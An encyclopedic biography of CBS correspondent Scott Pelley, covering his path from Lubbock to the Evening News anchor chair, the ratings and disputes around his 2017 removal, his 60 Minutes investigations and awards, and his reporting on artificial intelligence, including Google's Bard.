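# Scott Pelley: CBS News correspondent, Evening News anchor and 60 Minutes reporter

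## How did Scott Pelley rise from a Lubbock newsroom to the CBS anchor's chair, and why did he lose it?

Scott Pelley, born in San Antonio, Texas, on 28 July 1957, is an American television journalist who worked for CBS News for 37 years. He covered wars, disasters and the Clinton White House in the 1990s, anchored the network's nightly newscast from 2011 to 2017, and reported for its Sunday programme 60 Minutes from 2004. CBS fired him on 2 June 2026, a day after what CBS News (2026) called a "tense and confrontational exchange" with the new executive producer, who runs the programme and approves its stories.

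CBS, ABC and NBC are the three long-established American broadcast networks, and CBS News makes CBS's news programmes. 60 Minutes, on air since 1968, is a weekly news magazine made up of separately reported segments. Each segment has its own correspondent, who appears on air and conducts the interviews, working with a team of producers. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *CBS News fires Scott Pelley of ‘60 Minutes’* (2026) described it as the country's top-rated news programme. The CBS Evening News is a half-hour summary of the day's news, broadcast five nights a week, with a little over 21 minutes of reports. It competes directly with ABC's World News and NBC's Nightly News. The anchor presents it from the studio. Pelley was also its managing editor, which gave him a deciding say over what went into it.

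### Lubbock and Dallas

Pelley grew up in Lubbock, in west Texas, and got his first journalism job at 15 as a copy boy, running errands for the newsroom of the Lubbock Avalanche-Journal. He worked the overnight shift and "fell in love" with the news, according to *A hard shift*, a March 2012 profile in the Los Angeles Times.

He stayed in Lubbock to study journalism at Texas Tech University but left a few credit hours short of a degree. CBS's biographies say only that he "attended" the journalism school. The university's media college inducted him into its hall of fame in 2006, and the alumni association named him an Outstanding Alumnus in 2013.

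By then he had long since moved to television. CBS News' *Scott Pelley Bio*, which dates from his years at 60 Minutes II, the weekday companion to 60 Minutes, lists three local stations. He worked at KSEL in Lubbock from 1975, the year he turned 18, at KXAS in Dallas from 1978 to 1981, and at WFAA, also in Dallas, as a reporter and producer from 1982 to 1989. He had about fourteen years of local television behind him when CBS hired him as a reporter in New York in 1989, at age 31 or 32.

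### Reporting for the network

After a short time in New York, Pelley became a CBS correspondent in Dallas in 1990, though he spent much of the early part of that posting abroad. After Iraq invaded Kuwait, the network sent him to Dhahran, Saudi Arabia, for a year. He reported from Baghdad, broadcast live during Iraqi missile attacks on Saudi Arabia, and in 1991 went with the US Army's XVIII Airborne Corps as it attacked Iraqi forces in Iraq and Kuwait.

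Dallas put Pelley close to several major stories in the years that followed. In 1992 CBS assigned him to the presidential campaigns of Ross Perot, a Dallas businessman, and Bill Clinton, the governor of neighbouring Arkansas. In 1993 he covered the long siege near Waco, a short drive to the south, that followed a federal raid on the compound of the Branch Davidians, a religious sect. He covered the 1995 bombing that destroyed a federal building in Oklahoma City, and later the trial of Timothy McVeigh, who carried it out. He also reported on the 1993 bombing of the World Trade Center, the Northridge earthquake in Los Angeles, two major hurricanes and the space shuttle. His work on Waco won an Emmy, the main American television award, in 1994, and he won another in 1996 for covering the crash of TWA Flight 800 off Long Island.

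CBS made him chief White House correspondent in August 1997. Within months, the main story there was a criminal investigation into whether President Clinton had lied under oath about a relationship with Monica Lewinsky, a former White House intern. The Office of the Independent Counsel, a prosecutor's office that worked outside the normal chain of command, led the investigation. CBS credits Pelley with being first to report that Lewinsky had become a cooperating witness for the prosecutors, which was important because the case depended on what she would say. It also credits him with being first to report that they had subpoenaed Clinton to testify before a grand jury. Both claims come from a biography CBS published while he was anchor, which survives as Grabien's *Scott Pelley*, a repost on a media archive. The biography also says he broke "more stories than anyone" on the White House beat,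 but CBS was praising its own anchor and gave no count to support the claim.

He covered Clinton's impeachment and moved to 60 Minutes II in June 1999. On the morning of 11 September 2001 he was in a midtown Manhattan hotel, working on a story about mad cow disease, when he heard that a plane had struck the World Trade Center. He gathered a crew and headed downtown. He was reporting from the site when the North Tower collapsed, according to *Scott Pelley*, a later CBS News biography, and he stayed for three weeks, according to the Los Angeles Times. The attacks changed his work. For the next decade he travelled several times a year to the wars in Afghanistan and Iraq, from 2004 for 60 Minutes itself.

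### The newscast he took over

The anchor's job came open in 2011, when Katie Couric left. CBS had hired Couric away from NBC's morning programme five years earlier, and she became the first woman to anchor a network evening newscast alone, the American Journalism Review noted. The CBS Evening News stayed last among the three network evening newscasts, as it had been since the late 1990s under Dan Rather and then Bob Schieffer, the Associated Press (2012) reported. Pelley took over on 6 June 2011.

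He and CBS bet on hard news, covering politics, the economy and foreign affairs at the expense of features and celebrities. The shift had begun in Couric's last months but went much further under him. According to Pew Research Center's *The Year in News 2011*, CBS's evening newscast gave 30% of its airtime that year to two stories, the economy and the unrest in the Middle East, against 24% at ABC and 23% at NBC. Lifestyle, celebrity and sport took 7% at CBS and 11% at ABC. These figures include Couric's last five months. Andrew Tyndall, an analyst who tracks the content of the evening newscasts, made his own count in the autumn of 2011 and found that CBS had aired over 50% more economic coverage than either rival. The two counts were independent, and the difference they both found was probably large enough for viewers to notice.

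Pelley had the studio monitors that showed competing newscasts switched off. Beside his chair he put small framed photographs of the 15 CBS employees killed on assignment since the 1940s. He spent hours at the end of each day in the "fishbowl", the glass-walled office where the producers planned the programme. He was proud that CBS was the only network to go to Afghanistan for the tenth anniversary of the war, and he pushed to give more prominence to a story about how the remains of some of the September 11 dead ended up in a landfill. He kept working for 60 Minutes, mostly by giving up his weekends.

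### The audience, year by year

Nielsen, which measures American television audiences, reports an average for each broadcast season, which runs from September to September. Most of the figures below come from season summaries in the trade publication Adweek. Those for 2014–15 come from a press release by a rival, NBCUniversal News Group's *Nightly is #1 in All Categories for 3rd Quarter 2015* (2015), and those for 2016–17 come from Malone's *ABC Wins Evening News Season in Total Viewers, NBC Takes the Demo*. The CBS figures for 2010–11 are calculated from growth rates that Adweek gave for later seasons.

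| Season | NBC (millions) | ABC (millions) | CBS (millions) | Change at CBS | CBS viewers aged 25–54 (millions) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2010–11 (Couric until May) | 8.79 | 7.81 | about 5.85 | +3% | about 1.77 |
| 2011–12 | 8.53 | 7.49 | 6.03 | +3% | 1.76 |
| 2012–13 | 8.37 | 7.66 | 6.43 | +7% | 1.72 |
| 2013–14 | 8.85 | 8.00 | 6.75 | +5% | 1.66 |
| 2014–15 | 8.64 | 8.27 | 6.96 | +3% | 1.61 |
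| 2015–16 | 8.61 | 8.34 | 7.04 | +1% | 1.62 |
| 2016–17 (Pelley until June) | 8.20 | 8.30 | 6.58 | −6% | 1.45 |

CBS finished third in every one of these seasons. NBC led until 2016–17, when ABC passed it.

Seasonal viewing habits inflate the gain of 821,000 nightly viewers credited to Pelley in his first nine months. That period ran from June to March, and newscasts lose viewers in summer and regain them in winter. In 2016, for example, Adweek put CBS at 6.6 million viewers for the third quarter and 7.0 million for the season as a whole.

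The gains are much smaller when compared with the same weeks of the previous year. The Associated Press (2011) reported an average of 5.55 million viewers for Pelley's first five weeks, up 7% on Couric's audience a year before, while both rivals were up 5%. Guskin and Jurkowitz (2013), in *Network News*, suggested that 2011 was an outlier because it brought the Arab Spring, the Japanese earthquake and the killing of Osama bin Laden. CBS gained 3%, or under 200,000 viewers, over the full 2011–12 season, but the gain was uneven. Adweek reported that the programme was down 9% in the week of 4 June 2012, a year after Pelley's debut, compared with the same week of 2011.

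CBS was the only one of the three network evening newscasts to gain viewers in 2011–12, while NBC lost 3% and ABC 4%, according to Adweek. Billie Gold, who researched programmes for the advertising agency Carat, explained the gain in Next TV's *'NBC Nightly News' -- Like All Evening Newscasts -- Remains on Stable Ground*. She said Couric's ratings had dipped badly and some viewers came back because they felt Pelley had restored "a bit of news integrity". She did not expect CBS to make up much more ground.

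She was wrong about that, at least for a while. The larger gains came in the next two seasons, and by 2015–16 CBS had about 20% more viewers than in 2010–11, while ABC had grown by about 7% and NBC had shrunk slightly. CBS's gap with second-placed ABC narrowed from nearly 2 million viewers to 1.3 million. That is a real achievement in a declining business, and the news cycle doesn't easily explain it, because it was the same for all three networks.

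But the audience grew more slowly each year after 2012–13 and had almost stopped growing by 2016. CBS also had fewer viewers aged 25 to 54, the group advertisers pay most to reach, in 2015–16 than when Pelley started, so the bigger audience did not bring in proportionally more money. In his first season nearly all the added viewers were over 55, Next TV reported, and the median age of the audience rose by two years to 62.2. Rivals were losing younger viewers as well (NBC went from 2.60 million to 2.11 million), so the problem lay more with the evening news format than with his newscast.

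CBS's own accounts of the period are more favorable than the table. In September 2016 the network announced a sixth straight season of growth, which no evening newscast had managed since Nielsen introduced its current meters in 1987 (BroadwayWorld, *CBS EVENING NEWS Ends 2015-16 Broadcast Year with Highest Ratings*, 2016). The streak is real, but it began with the 2010–11 season, and Couric anchored the first eight months of that season, as Adweek noted at the time. CBS's biography of Pelley says he had added 1.5 million viewers by 2016, but comparing season with season, the gain is closer to 1.2 million. The higher figure fits if CBS counted from the 5.55 million of his first summer, which would be the same June problem.

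### Covering Trump

Pelley's last months as anchor were the first months of Donald Trump's presidency. He was unusually blunt on air when the president's statements did not match the facts, and this brought him more attention than his ratings ever had. Margaret Sullivan, The Washington Post's media columnist, wrote in March 2017 that he had set himself apart from his competitors by "pointed truth telling".

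The complaint was that this was commentary. A network anchor traditionally reports what a president said and how others replied, and leaves the verdict to the viewer. By that standard, an anchor who delivers the verdict has taken a side, even if the verdict is correct. Tyndall disagreed: "To me, it's not commentary. It's actual reporting." His opinion carries some weight because he had watched all three newscasts for years, though he had no count of minutes to back this judgement. His defence seems strongest where a reporter could check the president's claim, and weaker where the anchor was characterising the president's conduct or temper.

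All this had little visible effect on the audience figures. CBS lost 6% of its viewers in 2016–17, close to NBC's 5%. In May 2017 Adweek attributed the decline across all three newscasts to news followers turning to cable for the daily drama at the White House.

### The removal

CBS took Pelley off the Evening News in late May 2017 and moved him to 60 Minutes full-time. His tenure as anchor ended on 16 June. CBS handled the move badly. The network began clearing out his office while he was away on assignment, according to the Washington Examiner's *I was fired for pointing out CBS News ‘hostile work environment’*. It also had no permanent successor ready, so Anthony Mason filled in until Jeff Glor got the job.

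Some press reports at the time blamed the ratings, and the case for that is stronger than Pelley's defenders tend to allow. The programme had been gaining on its competitors, but by May 2017 it was losing viewers faster than they were. In the week of 15 May, just before the decision became public, CBS had 6.14 million viewers, 9% fewer than a year earlier, while both rivals were down 5%. The programme was also still third after six years with Pelley as anchor, though he had publicly predicted on his first anniversary that it would reach first place.

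Pelley gave his own explanation two years later, on 26 May 2019, in an interview on CNN's Reliable Sources. He said he lost the job "because I wouldn't stop complaining to management about the hostile work environment". By his account, he had told the president of CBS News four or five years earlier, in 2014 or 2015, that the way the division treated both women and men could not go on. Pelley said the president replied that he would lose his job if he "kept agitating about that internally". He said he also took the matter to the chairman of the parent company, CBS Corporation.

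Pelley named neither man, but the dates left little doubt that he meant David Rhodes, president of CBS News from 2011 to early 2019, and Leslie Moonves, the chairman. Rhodes told The Daily Beast, "That simply never happened", and added, as quoted in Primetimer's *I was dropped from CBS Evening News for complaining*, that if Pelley had such conversations with anybody, "it wasn't with me". CBS News replied that Pelley "was expressing his own opinion. We disagree." It said that it had been working for a safe and dignified workplace and that Pelley had supported those efforts. It gave no other reason for his removal.

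Later events make it easy to believe that Pelley had something to complain about. In November 2017, a few months after he left the anchor's chair, CBS dismissed Charlie Rose, a host of its morning programme, after several women said he had made unwanted sexual advances. In 2018 the company forced out Moonves over allegations of sexual harassment, which he denied. Jeff Fager, the executive producer of 60 Minutes, also left that year after allegations about the workplace he ran, which he denied too. But Pelley's claims that he complained to Rhodes and that Rhodes threatened him rest on his word against Rhodes's. People who knew the news division had long described relations between the two as strained, which fits Pelley's story but would also fit an ordinary quarrel about the programme.

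The audience figures don't settle which explanation is right. The newscast's growth up to 2016 shows that Pelley had not been failing all along, but it doesn't prove his supporters' argument that ratings were a pretext, because executives could have looked at the spring of 2017 and decided that the programme had peaked. The timing doesn't fit either explanation neatly. If Rhodes made his threat in 2014 or 2015, he waited at least two years to carry it out, including seasons when a removal would have been hard to justify. The delay could mean that the complaints were not the reason, or that falling ratings gave management an opening it had wanted for some time, in which case both explanations would be partly true.

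## What did he report for 60 Minutes, and what were his awards for?

Pelley joined the weekday programme 60 Minutes II in June 1999 and moved to the Sunday programme, 60 Minutes, in 2004. Accounts that credit him with 27 years at 60 Minutes count from 1999, while CBS counts from 2004. CBS News called the 2024–25 season his 21st, so he had just finished his 22nd when the network fired him. His 1999 report for 60 Minutes II on child slavery in India's tobacco trade won a prize from the association Investigative Reporters and Editors.

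### Making a segment

A producer usually finds a 60 Minutes story, reads the documents, persuades people to talk and works out what each of them can prove. The correspondent then does the main interviews and films scenes in the field, writes the script with the producer and narrates it. An editor cuts the footage, and the executive producer watches the result and can demand changes or reject it. Correspondents work on other stories with other producers at the same time, so one person can appear on the programme often.

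Pelley was one of 13 people on TVWeek's list of Emmy credits for "The Blowout", a 2010 report on an oil rig explosion. The others were three senior editors and executives, two producers and seven co-producers. The list leaves out the camera and sound crews.

Much of the correspondent's own work never reaches the air either. Pelley interviewed a Marine sergeant for several hours, and the recordings CBS had not broadcast filled eight discs of about 30 minutes each, according to O'Toole (2009), in *United States v. Wuterich*, a military appeals court ruling. Producers had a large part in choosing the few minutes that viewers saw. Juries therefore give their prizes to teams, so Pelley's totals count the prizes won by teams he belonged to.

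### Haditha

The sergeant was Frank Wuterich. On 19 November 2005, in the Iraqi town of Haditha, a roadside bomb killed a Marine in his squad and wounded two others. The squad then killed 24 Iraqi civilians, including women and small children. Pelley and his producers, Shawn Efran and Solly Granatstein, wanted to know whether this was a massacre or the Marines had followed their training.

They worked on it for a year. They studied documents and visual evidence and interviewed relatives, officials, journalists and Iraqi eyewitnesses, according to the citation in the Peabody Awards' *60 Minutes*. They also persuaded Wuterich to talk while he faced 18 murder charges. None of the Marines involved had spoken publicly until then, according to TVWeek's *Peabody Award Winners* (2008).

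In the broadcast, preserved as CBS News' *The Killings In Haditha* (2007), Pelley first had Wuterich explain the rule for using deadly force. Before shooting to kill, Marines had to positively identify a target by a weapon, a hostile act or hostile intent. Pelley then tested each of that morning's decisions against that rule. Wuterich had shot five unarmed men who, he said, were running from a car. When Pelley asked how running away amounted to hostile intent, Wuterich answered that the men might have set off the bomb. Pelley also asked whether he had seen fire coming from the first house his men stormed. Wuterich said he had seen no muzzle flashes, but it was "the only logical place". When he described rolling a grenade through the crack of a door, Pelley told him that this was "taking a chance on anything that could be behind that door". "Well that's what we do," Wuterich replied. In the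 second house, the Marines had killed a family with children aged 2, 3, 9 and 14. Wuterich said that, looking back, there probably hadn't been a threat there.

Pelley left the verdict to a military jury. But Wuterich, the squad leader, told him that the Marines had attacked a house without seeing anyone shoot from it. Donovan Campbell, a Marine officer who had cleared at least 50 houses, said that you almost always had to see the enemy first. The report won a Peabody, one of the main American awards for broadcasting. The interview is harder on Wuterich than CBS News suggested when it announced the prize. The network said the report had "questioned the conventional wisdom" about the killings, which makes it sound like a defence of the Marines.

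The editing was still arguably too kind to Wuterich. In footage that prosecutors later showed in court, he said that after the bomb he felt no emotion and "was essentially like a machine", Fox News reported. CBS's text of the broadcast includes only a milder remark, that his emotion "was pushed back" and his training took over. The two remarks mean roughly the same thing, but the first is much more disturbing and bears directly on whether he was looking for threats or just killing.

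CBS fought for years to keep that footage from the prosecutors. It gave them the broadcast but argued that the First Amendment protects a reporter's unused material, even when nobody supplied it in confidence. A military judge twice ruled for the network. In August 2009 O'Toole's court overruled him, holding that military law recognised no such privilege on these facts. The dispute delayed the court-martial. It began in January 2012, and the lead prosecutor played parts of the interview in his opening statement, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Court-martial begins in Marine killing of 24 Iraqis* (2012). Jurors later watched three hours of it.

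They never reached a verdict because Wuterich pleaded guilty to negligent dereliction of duty. Prosecutors dropped the manslaughter charges, and he served no time, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Marine gets no jail time in killing of 24 Iraqi civilians*. Of the seven other Marines charged, six had their cases dropped and one was acquitted. In 2024, The New Yorker's *The Haditha Massacre Photos* drew on pictures that the military had tried for years to keep from the public. That December, a group of senators asked the Pentagon's inspector general whether the department was following its own rules on alleged war crimes, according to Senator Elizabeth Warren's office (2024).

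### The container from Denver

"The Wasteland", broadcast on 9 November 2008, won more prizes than anything else Pelley did. He and Granatstein investigated what happens to the computers and televisions that Americans hand in for recycling.

In CBS News' *Following The Trail Of Toxic E-Waste* (2008), the crew found a shipping container full of monitors in the yard of Executive Recycling, a Colorado company that promised to recycle everything "right here in the U.S." Each monitor's picture tube held several pounds of lead, and US law forbids exporting the monitors without special permission. The crew wrote down the container's number and followed it to the port of Tacoma, then 7,459 miles to Hong Kong.

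From there they went to Guiyu, a town in southern China where labourers earned $8 a day breaking up electronics by hand. Police took the crew to the mayor, who showed them one tidy workshop and sent them away. They came back the next day in a different car and filmed until several men attacked them and stole a soil sample.

Back in Colorado, the company's chief executive, Brandon Richter, warned Pelley about the dangers of sending waste to China. Pelley then showed him a photograph of the container in Richter's yard. Richter said his company had not filled it and told Pelley, "you don't have all your facts straight". His lawyer later said someone had exported the monitors in the company's name without its permission.

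It was an ambush, but the programme had evidence beyond the photograph. Hong Kong customs had opened the container, found picture tubes and sent it back. Investigators from the Government Accountability Office, which works for Congress, had also posed as a foreign buyer, and Executive Recycling offered them 1,500 monitors and 1,200 televisions. Another 42 American companies were willing to make similar deals.

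The courts mostly supported the report. In December 2012, a jury convicted the company, Richter and a vice president of fraud, smuggling, environmental crimes and obstruction of justice. About 160 of the company's export containers had held more than 100,000 picture tubes, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office, District of Colorado, in *Executive Recycling Company And Executives Sentenced For Fraud And International Environmental Crimes* (2013). The judge fined the company $4.5 million and sentenced Richter to 30 months in prison. An appeals court later reversed part of this, Staub reported in *Notorious '60 Minutes' e-scrap executives re-sentenced* (2017). Richter then pleaded guilty to one count of wire fraud. His obstruction conviction still stood, and he received a new sentence of 22 months.

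The most substantial criticism of the report came from a recycler whom the programme's researchers had interviewed for over an hour. In the blog post *Wikipedia Talk* (2023), the recycler called Jim Puckett, the programme's guide in China, a "fanatic anti-globalist" who made up statistics, in particular an "80% waste" estimate. Puckett ran the Basel Action Network, a group that campaigns against exporting toxic waste. The recycler also claimed to have given CBS, before the broadcast, pictures and film that disproved Puckett.

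The blogger has a stake in the argument, and the 80% figure does not appear in CBS's text of the report. The case against Executive Recycling also did not depend on Puckett's word. The complaint is stronger when applied to the report's wider picture of the trade. Pelley relied on Puckett in Hong Kong and Guiyu, and on Greenpeace for footage of the work and introductions to the workers, so two campaigning groups shaped much of what viewers saw of China. Nobody in the report argued that some exported computers get repaired and reused.

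### Deepwater Horizon and Duke

In April 2010 an explosion on the Deepwater Horizon, a drilling rig in the Gulf of Mexico, killed 11 workers and started the largest accidental oil spill in history. Within a month Pelley reported a two-part story on what had gone wrong beforehand. He built it around an interview with a survivor, Mike Williams, the rig's chief electronics technician, who described a series of mishaps in the weeks before the blast. Williams said one of them had damaged a seal in the device meant to shut the well in an emergency.

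"The Blowout" won a duPont-Columbia Award, which Columbia University gives for broadcast journalism. The judges said the interview "provided valuable clues about what went wrong", as quoted in Talking Biz News' *Business stories among duPont award winners*. "Clues" seems the right word, since this was one witness's account and the official investigations had barely begun. The judges also praised the graphics, which helped viewers follow what had happened underground.

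Pelley and the producer Kyra Darnton spent seven months investigating Anil Potti's cancer research at Duke University for "Deception at Duke", broadcast in 2012. Five years before the broadcast, Duke had announced a way of matching chemotherapy to each patient's genetic makeup, based on the work of Potti, one of its rising stars. The university put him in television commercials, and more than 100 cancer patients volunteered for trials. According to the citation in the Peabody Awards' *Deception at Duke*, the results had been falsified where they didn't fit Potti's theories.

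Other scientists had gone through Potti's data and grown suspicious before 60 Minutes reported the fraud, and the Peabody jury was careful to honour the programme for "confirming and clarifying" it. Pelley added the patients' side. Walter Jacobs, whose wife died three months after entering a trial, told him, "We felt that he was going to give us a chance."

### The interviews

Pelley tends to interview powerful people as he did Wuterich, by asking how something they said or were responsible for fits with what happened.

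In January 2007 Pelley asked President George W. Bush whether he owed the Iraqi people an apology for not providing better security after the invasion. Bush said no, and that Iraqis owed Americans a debt of gratitude. Allen Neuharth, the founder of USA Today, wrote that Pelley "threw hardballs".

Three months later he interviewed George Tenet, who had run the CIA before and after the September 11 attacks. Tenet said he had been alarmed about al-Qaeda in the summer of 2001. Pelley asked why he hadn't simply told President Bush, whom he met every morning, that he needed authority to act at once. Tenet replied that the government didn't work that way, because such requests went through the national security adviser. Bob Woodward, the Washington Post reporter, wrote that Pelley had "nailed the crucial question". In the same interview Tenet repeatedly insisted that the CIA did not torture people,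 and Pelley kept naming prisoners and techniques until Tenet said he wouldn't discuss techniques.

Pelley's 2009 interview with Ben Bernanke was the first with a chairman of the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, in decades. Pelley asked plainly whether the Fed was spending taxpayers' money to rescue the banks. Bernanke said it was not, because the Fed used a computer to increase the balances in the banks' accounts. He agreed that this was effectively printing money. Central bankers seldom say this so bluntly, and when Pelley interviewed him again in December 2010, Bernanke called the idea that the Fed was printing money a myth.

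In 2013 Pelley interviewed seven of the families who had lost children in the shooting at Sandy Hook Elementary School in Newtown, Connecticut. The judges of the duPont awards praised the interview for its "courage and candor", but gave the prize to all of CBS News's coverage of the shooting, which included a false report that the gunman's mother taught at the school. CBS later acknowledged the error, which other news organisations had also made, according to TVWeek's *NBC and CBS Win duPont Awards for Breaking News* (2013). The error wasn't in the interview, but Pelley was anchor and managing editor of the Evening News at the time, so he was closer to the wider coverage than a visiting correspondent would have been.

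Pelley interviewed Ukrainian president Volodymyr Zelenskyy in Kyiv on 7 April 2022, six weeks into the Russian invasion. They talked about the killings of civilians in the suburb of Bucha, and Zelenskyy said of NATO's members that he was "no longer interested in their diplomacy". CBS News posted the whole hour online for Ukrainian speakers, so anyone could see what the broadcast had left out.

Pelley also covered subjects other than wars and presidents. In 2023 he reported on artificial intelligence at Google, artificial limbs that restore a sense of touch, and a company that illegally hired 102 children to help clean slaughterhouses. His story on the Webb space telescope drew a complaint, which CBS News published, that it was "disgusting" to discuss the Big Bang on Easter.

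### Truth Worth Telling

CBS describes Pelley's 2019 book, *Truth Worth Telling: A Reporter's Search for Meaning in the Stories of Our Times*, as a set of profiles of people, famous and not, who discovered the meaning of their lives during historic events. The subtitle suggests that reporters have a duty both to get the facts right and to give the public some sense of why they matter.

Most of Pelley's awards were for stories like "The Wasteland". In 2011, as he prepared to take over the Evening News, he told CBS News that he hoped to bring that kind of work to the newscast because viewers wanted "original reporting, unique insight, and reporters who just never give up".

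### Counting the awards

CBS says Pelley won 51 Emmys, which it calls a record, along with four duPont-Columbia Awards and three Peabodys. The table lists the duPonts, the Peabodys and other major awards from his time at CBS.

| Award | Year | Given for |
|---|---|---|
| Peabody | 2007 | "The Killings in Haditha" |
| Peabody | 2008 | Report on Remote Area Medical, a charity that runs free clinics for uninsured Americans |
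| Peabody | 2012 | "Deception at Duke" |
| duPont-Columbia | 2011 | "The Blowout" |
| duPont-Columbia | 2014 | CBS News coverage of the Newtown shooting |
| duPont-Columbia | 2016 | Report on the 2013 nerve gas attack near Damascus |
| duPont-Columbia | 2020 | Report on the separation of migrant families at the US border |
| George Polk | 2008 | "The Wasteland" |
| Gerald Loeb (business journalism) | 2009 | "The Wasteland" |
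| Gerald Loeb | 2012 | "The Next Housing Shock" |
| Overseas Press Club | 2010 | "The All-American Canal", on migrants who drowned at the Mexican border |
| Overseas Press Club | 2012 | "Killing Bin Laden" |
| Walter Cronkite (Arizona State University) | 2016 | Excellence in journalism |
| Writers Guild of America | 2024 | "Healing and Hope" |
| Writers Guild of America | 2025 | "The Resistance" |

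Biographies often differ from this table by a year, usually because they use the date of the ceremony. Peabodys are dated by the year of the broadcast, so the 2012 award for "Deception at Duke" was presented in 2013. Adweek likewise reported the Polk for "The Wasteland" as a 2008 award, though Pelley, Granatstein and the co-producer Nicole Young collected it in April 2009. The duPonts are dated by the year of the ceremony.

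The totals also depend on which awards count as Pelley's. The Evening News won a Peabody for 2011 and a duPont in 2013 for "Inside Syria", a set of undercover reports by Clarissa Ward. Pelley's name was on the newscast, and the Peabody Awards credited him as anchor and managing editor, but neither prize is usually listed as his. Leaving them out seems fair to Ward, but it is a little inconsistent with including the Newtown duPont, which the duPont-Columbia Awards' *2014 duPont-Columbia Award Winners* credits only to CBS News.

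Sources disagree about how many Emmys Pelley has won, mostly because the number has risen over time. A Vail Symposium speaker biography lists 41, and its mention of the "51-year history" of 60 Minutes dates it to about 2019. CBS was giving the number as 51 by the 2024–25 season. Some other biographies list 37 and are presumably older still. The Vail biography also credits his Emmys to the Academy of Television Arts and Sciences, but news Emmys come from a different body, the National Academy of Television Arts and Sciences (NATAS's *National Academy of Television Arts and Sciences Announces Winners* (2014)).

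One report can win Emmys in several categories, so Pelley's 51 Emmys were not for 51 different stories. "The Blowout" won two on one night in September 2011, according to the Los Angeles Times' *'60 Minutes' sweeps News and Documentary Emmys* (2011). "The Wasteland" won one, for best report in a news magazine, but CBS News said it was the story's sixth major award, a record for the programme.

CBS also says that Pelley won "half of all major awards earned by 60 Minutes during his tenure". Nobody outside the network can check this, because CBS has not listed the awards or said which ones it considers major. On 28 January 2026, four months before CBS fired him, Pelley and Michel Martin of NPR presented that year's duPont awards at Columbia University, according to Columbia Journalism School's *2026 duPont-Columbia Award Honorees Announced* (2026).

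## How did artificial intelligence become one of his subjects, and how well did he report it?

Pelley first reported on artificial intelligence (AI) in January 2019, nearly four years before ChatGPT was released. He returned to AI twice in 2023 and once in 2025.

| First broadcast | Main guest | Guest's position at the time | What the guest expected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13 January 2019 | Kai-Fu Lee | Venture capitalist in Beijing | No AGI within 30 years, possibly never |
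| 16 April 2023 | Sundar Pichai | Chief executive of Google and its parent, Alphabet | "Very capable intelligence" within ten years |
| 8 October 2023 | Geoffrey Hinton | Computer scientist, retired from Google | Systems that may reason better than people within five years |
| 20 April 2025 | Demis Hassabis | Chief executive of Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory | AGI in five to ten years |

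AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches people across a wide range of mental tasks.

CBS has not explained why these stories went to Pelley. Different producers made the 2019 report and the two from 2023, so he doesn't seem to have had a standing AI team. AI was also a small part of his work. The archive page that carries CBS News' *Utah's governor calls for civility and unity after Charlie Kirk's murder* lists one AI story by him from 2025, the Hassabis interview, alongside his reports on Ukraine, Gaza, injured veterans and fired government watchdogs. The episode titles listed with CBS's *4/19/2026* (2026) suggest he did no further AI stories between February and April 2026, though they don't name the correspondents.

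Other CBS journalists also covered AI. Charlie Rose reported on it for 60 Minutes before Pelley did. Anderson Cooper reported in November 2025 on warnings from the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, and Bill Whitaker covered humanoid robots two months later. Brook Silva-Braga interviewed Hinton before Pelley did, for CBS's morning programme in March 2023, according to CBS News' *Web exclusive*. After Pelley's dismissal, 60 Minutes ran stories on data centres in September 2026 and on jobs in October, according to CBS's *Episode Guide* (2026).

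### The "oracle of AI"

In CBS News' *Facial and emotional recognition; how one man is advancing artificial intelligence*, Pelley called Kai-Fu Lee "the oracle of AI". Lee had worked for Apple, Microsoft and Google before investing in Chinese technology companies, and he had a new book out. Face++, a recognition system that Lee had invested in, estimated Pelley's age as 61, which was wrong by a few days.

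The report explained clearly how such systems work. Programmers once wrote rules for telling two faces apart, using measurements such as the distance between the eyes. With deep learning, the newer method, they show the computer many pictures of each person and let it find the differences. Pelley told viewers there was "a lot of hype" about AI. He said calling it intelligence might not be "very smart", because a typical system could do one thing well but couldn't apply what it had learned to anything else.

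Pelley also asked Lee about surveillance, and what President Xi Jinping meant when he called technology the sharp weapon of the modern state. Lee said he was no expert on Xi's thoughts. When Pelley raised the fear that governments would use AI to crush dissent, Lee said his firm didn't invest in that area. "But governments do," Pelley replied. He got no real answer, but viewers could see Lee avoiding the question. Pelley got further with a follow-up on jobs. Lee had said AI would displace about 40% of the world's jobs in 15 years, and when Pelley repeated the figure, Lee changed "displaced" to "displaceable".

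The report was weaker on ordinary Chinese people. Pelley asked one college student whether she worried about her privacy. She said she didn't, and he went on to describe "a pliant public".

### Inside Google

By April 2023 Microsoft had linked its search engine to a chatbot, and Google had released its own, called Bard. 60 Minutes gave Google two segments, lasting more than 25 minutes in all, published as CBS News' *Is artificial intelligence advancing too quickly?*

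Two Google executives, Sissie Hsiao and James Manyika, introduced Pelley to Bard. It took five seconds to summarise the New Testament in 17 words and another four to produce a Latin version. Pelley gave it a six-word story often attributed to Ernest Hemingway, "For sale. Baby shoes. Never worn", and asked Bard to finish it. Bard wrote about a man whose wife could not conceive and a stranger grieving after a miscarriage. "I am rarely speechless," Pelley said. "I don't know what to make of this."

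Bard's abilities are now outdated. Google renamed it Gemini, and Alphabet said in October 2026 that the Gemini app had passed one billion monthly users.

Manyika explained that Bard ran on a language model, a program that learns from an enormous amount of text to predict which words are likely to come next. After "peanut butter", for example, the most likely next word is "jelly". Pelley said outright that such machines were not sentient, and Manyika agreed, so Pelley can't fairly be accused of presenting Bard as conscious. But he spent more time on his astonishment than on the explanation. Later he asked Pichai how a program that only predicts words could write about pain and redemption. Manyika had already mostly answered this by saying that people had put their feelings into the books Bard learned from.

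Some of the narration was careless. Pelley said Bard had "microchips more than 100-thousand times faster than the human brain". *The AI revolution*, a companion article from CBS News, gave the figure as 100 times. CBS gave no source for either number.

Pelley's first question to Pichai was whether society was prepared for what was coming. Pichai said no, in the sense that institutions adapt more slowly than the technology changes, but he was optimistic because more people had begun to worry early about AI than about any earlier technology. Pelley was tougher when Pichai called AI a "black box" whose makers can't fully say why it gives a particular answer. "And yet, you've turned it loose on society?" he asked. Pichai replied, "I don't think we fully understand how a human mind works either." AIwire's *Sundar Pichai Interview Stokes Debate on True Capabilities of AI Chatbots* quotes Emily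 Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, who called this reply a "rhetorical sleight of hand" because companies don't release human minds on the public. Pelley's question was a good one, but the broadcast moved on without an answer.

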